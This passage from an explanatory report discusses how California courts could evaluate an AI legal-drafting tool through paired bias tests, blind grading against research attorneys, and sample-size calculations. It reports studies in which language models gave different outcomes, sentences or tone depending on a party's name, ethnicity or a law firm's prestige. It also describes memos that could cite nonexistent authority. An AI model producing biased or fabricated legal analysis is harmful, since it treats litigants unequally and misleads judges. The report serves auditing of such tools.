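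The ban on discrimination adds little to existing law. A subcommittee of presiding judges and court executives called the word "unlawfully" redundant. The task force kept the word and acknowledged that such discrimination was already illegal. It told the Judicial Council of California that it had included the ban mainly to alert courts that AI can produce biased output.

The duty to remove biased content works when the bias is visible. If a draft says a witness is less believable because she speaks with an accent, the research attorney can delete the sentence. The duty is harder to apply in a Racial Justice Act case, where the ruling may have to quote a slur as evidence. A court should state in its policy that users may keep quoted evidence. For a similar reason, the task force rejected a proposal to make users review their prompts for bias. An attorney researching a discrimination claim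 may have to describe discriminatory language.

Neither duty is well suited to catching a pattern spread over many cases. Suppose the tool recommends $48,000 in attorney fees for a plaintiff named Guadalupe Hernández. The evidence supports anything from $45,000 to $55,000, and the draft explains the figure well, so nobody reading it would find anything to remove. If the tool would have recommended $51,000 for a plaintiff named Claire Murphy on the same papers, only comparing the two recommendations would reveal the difference.

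### How a paired test works

In a paired test, the evaluator runs the same motion through the tool twice, changing only a detail that shouldn't matter. In the supermarket case, a court employee could change the shopper's name from Claire Murphy to Guadalupe Hernández throughout the briefs, exhibits and file names. The employee would then compare the two drafts' recommended outcomes, the evidence they mention and their tone toward the shopper.

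Language models can answer the same question differently on different runs, so a single changed outcome proves little. The evaluator also needs control pairs that differ only trivially, such as by one synonym, to measure how often the tool's answer changes without a relevant difference in the input.

The direction of the changes matters as well as their number. Suppose the court tests 400 pairs and the recommended winner changes in 12 of them, or 3 percent. If six changes favor each name, the tool is somewhat erratic but shows no sign of favoring either. If 11 of the 12 favor Murphy, it looks biased. If changes were equally likely to favor either name, a split at least that lopsided, in either direction, would occur only about 0.6 percent of the time, the same as in 12 tosses of a fair coin.

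Details besides race are worth changing. Socioeconomic status is on the rule's list, so the court could also test whether the tool treats a tenant differently from a homeowner. It could replace a large law firm's name with a solo lawyer's.

This method is hard to apply to Racial Justice Act petitions, because race is part of the claim. Changing a petitioner from Black to white could turn a strong claim into a meaningless one. The evaluator could instead change the petitioner's group, for example from Black to Latino, along with all the related evidence, and check whether equally strong petitions advance equally often. Lawyers who know the cases well would need to write these pairs.

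### What recent bias studies found

The most relevant recent test found that names and race had little effect on language models' decisions. For *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) wrote 3,000 short decision problems in ten fields, including criminal justice and law, and ran paired tests on samples of them with 11 models. Changing a name or other demographic detail changed 2.2 percent of the decisions on average. Trivial edits changed about 5 percent, so the demographic effect was no larger than the models' ordinary variation.

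Other details had larger effects. Changing a source's prestige altered 5.8 percent of decisions, and rewording the same facts more positively or negatively altered 5.0 percent. Much of the effect came from finance problems, and the rates for criminal justice were near zero. A court should still check whether Learned Hand gives extra weight to a famous law firm or to the side that describes its facts more skillfully.

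Courts have good reasons not to treat this as clearance for criminal cases. Each model's demographic score came from only about 100 problems, and the study didn't report whether the changes favored one group. The study also included 300 problems built from real Florida defendants' records. GPT-5.2, the only model tested on those problems, changed its answers more often than the average for the invented problems.

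Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) reached a much less favorable conclusion in *LLMs on Trial*. They took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments, changed details such as the defendant's ethnicity or sex to produce 177,100 versions of the case facts, and had 16 models propose sentences. They counted a model as inconsistent if its sentences varied when such details changed, and as biased only if the sentences shifted systematically in one direction. They found both problems throughout, and bias was most pronounced for demographic details. Newer and larger models were not significantly fairer.

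The models are now old and the cases come from another legal system. But the two studies also measured different things. Basu and Chakraborty counted how often answers changed between fixed choices, while Hu and colleagues measured bias mainly in months of prison time. A model could add two months to one group's sentences without changing any answer from yes to no. A court that tests Learned Hand should therefore compare amounts, such as fees and sentences, as well as who wins.

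Hiding names from the tool is unlikely to be enough to prevent bias. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) examined five models' explanations of automated decisions about people. The explanations differed between social groups in accuracy, tone and the facts they covered. Withholding the protected characteristics didn't remove all the differences, and neither did using a more accurate and expensive model. A court would therefore need to compare how the summaries describe each party, even when the recommended outcomes match.

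All of this research tested models on their own. Learned Hand adds its own instructions, sources and checks, which could make its drafts more or less biased than those of the underlying models.

### Designing a sound evaluation

If Los Angeles tests the tool only on decided motions, as its spokesperson says, it already has one part of a good evaluation. The court should choose the motions at random within each type, because a company or an enthusiastic judge might pick easy ones. It should also remove the original ruling and memo from the file and from the judge's writing samples, so the tool can't copy the answer.

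Agreement with the original ruling is an imperfect measure of accuracy, since the judge may have been wrong. Including some rulings that an appellate court later reversed would show whether the tool repeats the judge's mistake.

The court says it compares Learned Hand with research attorneys. To do that fairly, it could take a memo from each on the same motion, put both in the same format, and give them to graders who don't know which is which. The graders should be judges or senior attorneys from outside the pilot who never worked on the case. Research attorneys make mistakes too, so counting only the tool's errors wouldn't show whether it is worse than they are.

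A simple total would also mislead, because ten wrong page numbers do less harm than one missing witness. The graders could sort errors like this:

| Severity | Meaning | Example from the supermarket case |
|---|---|---|
| Serious | Could change the outcome, or cites authority that doesn't exist | The memo leaves out the employee's testimony about walking past the spill |
| Moderate | Misstates the law or the record without affecting the outcome | A cited case doesn't support the point, but another cited case does |
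| Minor | Easy to notice and fix | The memo gives the wrong page of the deposition |

The court should grade the memos as the tool wrote them, to measure the software, and again after an attorney has checked them, to measure what would reach the judge. A large gap between the two grades would mean that safety depends on attorneys continuing to check carefully when they are busy.

Measuring time savings requires a similar comparison. The court could randomly assign attorneys to prepare some already-decided motions with the tool and others without it, and have them record all their hours, including time spent checking and correcting.

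Schwartz would also track appeals, litigants' confidence, possible disparate impacts and judges' workload for as long as a court uses such a tool. He would allow only tools validated for the specific task. Under that principle, good results on discovery motions wouldn't justify using Learned Hand for parole revocation. According to *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026), bias tests can overstate or understate a disparity if the test cases don't represent the people the system serves.

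Someone other than the company and the pilot's sponsors should run the evaluation. The contracting manual requires a neutral party to conduct or validate the initial risk assessment when a court's technology department both requests a product and handles its purchase. The same precaution makes sense when deciding whether to expand the tool's use. The court already has ties to outside researchers through a research collaboration in which Stanford's Legal Design Lab is developing legal help with the court's users (Stanford University, 2026). The judiciary-controlled sandbox that Ho and Martin propose could give such researchers a secure place to work.

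Family cases may be the hardest to evaluate. Susan Bassi, an investigative journalist who opposed the AI rules, told the task force that more than a million California hearings a year go undocumented. If a custody ruling depended on testimony that nobody transcribed, the graders can't tell whether the tool's memo missed something important.

### How many motions are enough

If the court grades the tool's memos on 300 randomly chosen motions and finds no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1 percent. If the rate were exactly 1 percent, the chance of finding none in 300 memos would be 0.99 to the 300th power, or about 4.9 percent. The court could therefore rule out a rate of 1 percent or more with 95 percent confidence, but not a rate slightly below that.

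Dividing 3 by the number of motions tested gives a quick approximation. The table gives the exact figures and the number of serious errors that could occur if courts used the tool on 10,000 similar motions.

| Motions tested with no serious error | Highest error rate still plausible at 95% confidence | Serious errors in 10,000 motions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | About 580 |
| 100 | 3.0% | About 300 |
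| 300 | 1.0% | About 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | About 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 10 |

The true rate could be far lower than these upper limits. The limits also describe the tool's memos before anyone checks them, and careful attorneys would catch some of the errors. But a single serious error among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6 percent.

If the 300 motions are spread evenly over six types, the court has only 50 of each. Finding no errors in the 50 summary judgment motions would still leave an error rate of up to 5.8 percent plausible for that type. If the 300 include no motions to suppress, the test puts no upper limit on the error rate for those motions. A major model update would also weaken the earlier results, because the court would have tested a different product.

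Comparing the tool with research attorneys can take even more work. If attorneys made serious errors in 1 percent of memos and the tool in 2 percent, the court would need roughly 2,300 memos from each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A pilot with six judges is unlikely to produce that many in a year. The court could use a pilot of this size to identify a clearly bad tool, but not to show that a good one is as safe as a careful attorney.

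Courts could get a larger sample by pooling their results. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* describes auditors who combine statistics from separate tests. This approach would let Los Angeles and Riverside share error counts without exchanging case files. The paper also warns that participants with a stake in the outcome may distort the total, so the courts would need common grading rules and a way to check each other's work.

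Even pooling wouldn't help much with death penalty habeas petitions, which are rare and differ greatly from one another. Riverside is unlikely to find 300 comparable decided petitions. For cases like these, a court could use the tool only to locate documents and testimony in the record, not to recommend whether a petition should succeed, and have attorneys continue their own search.
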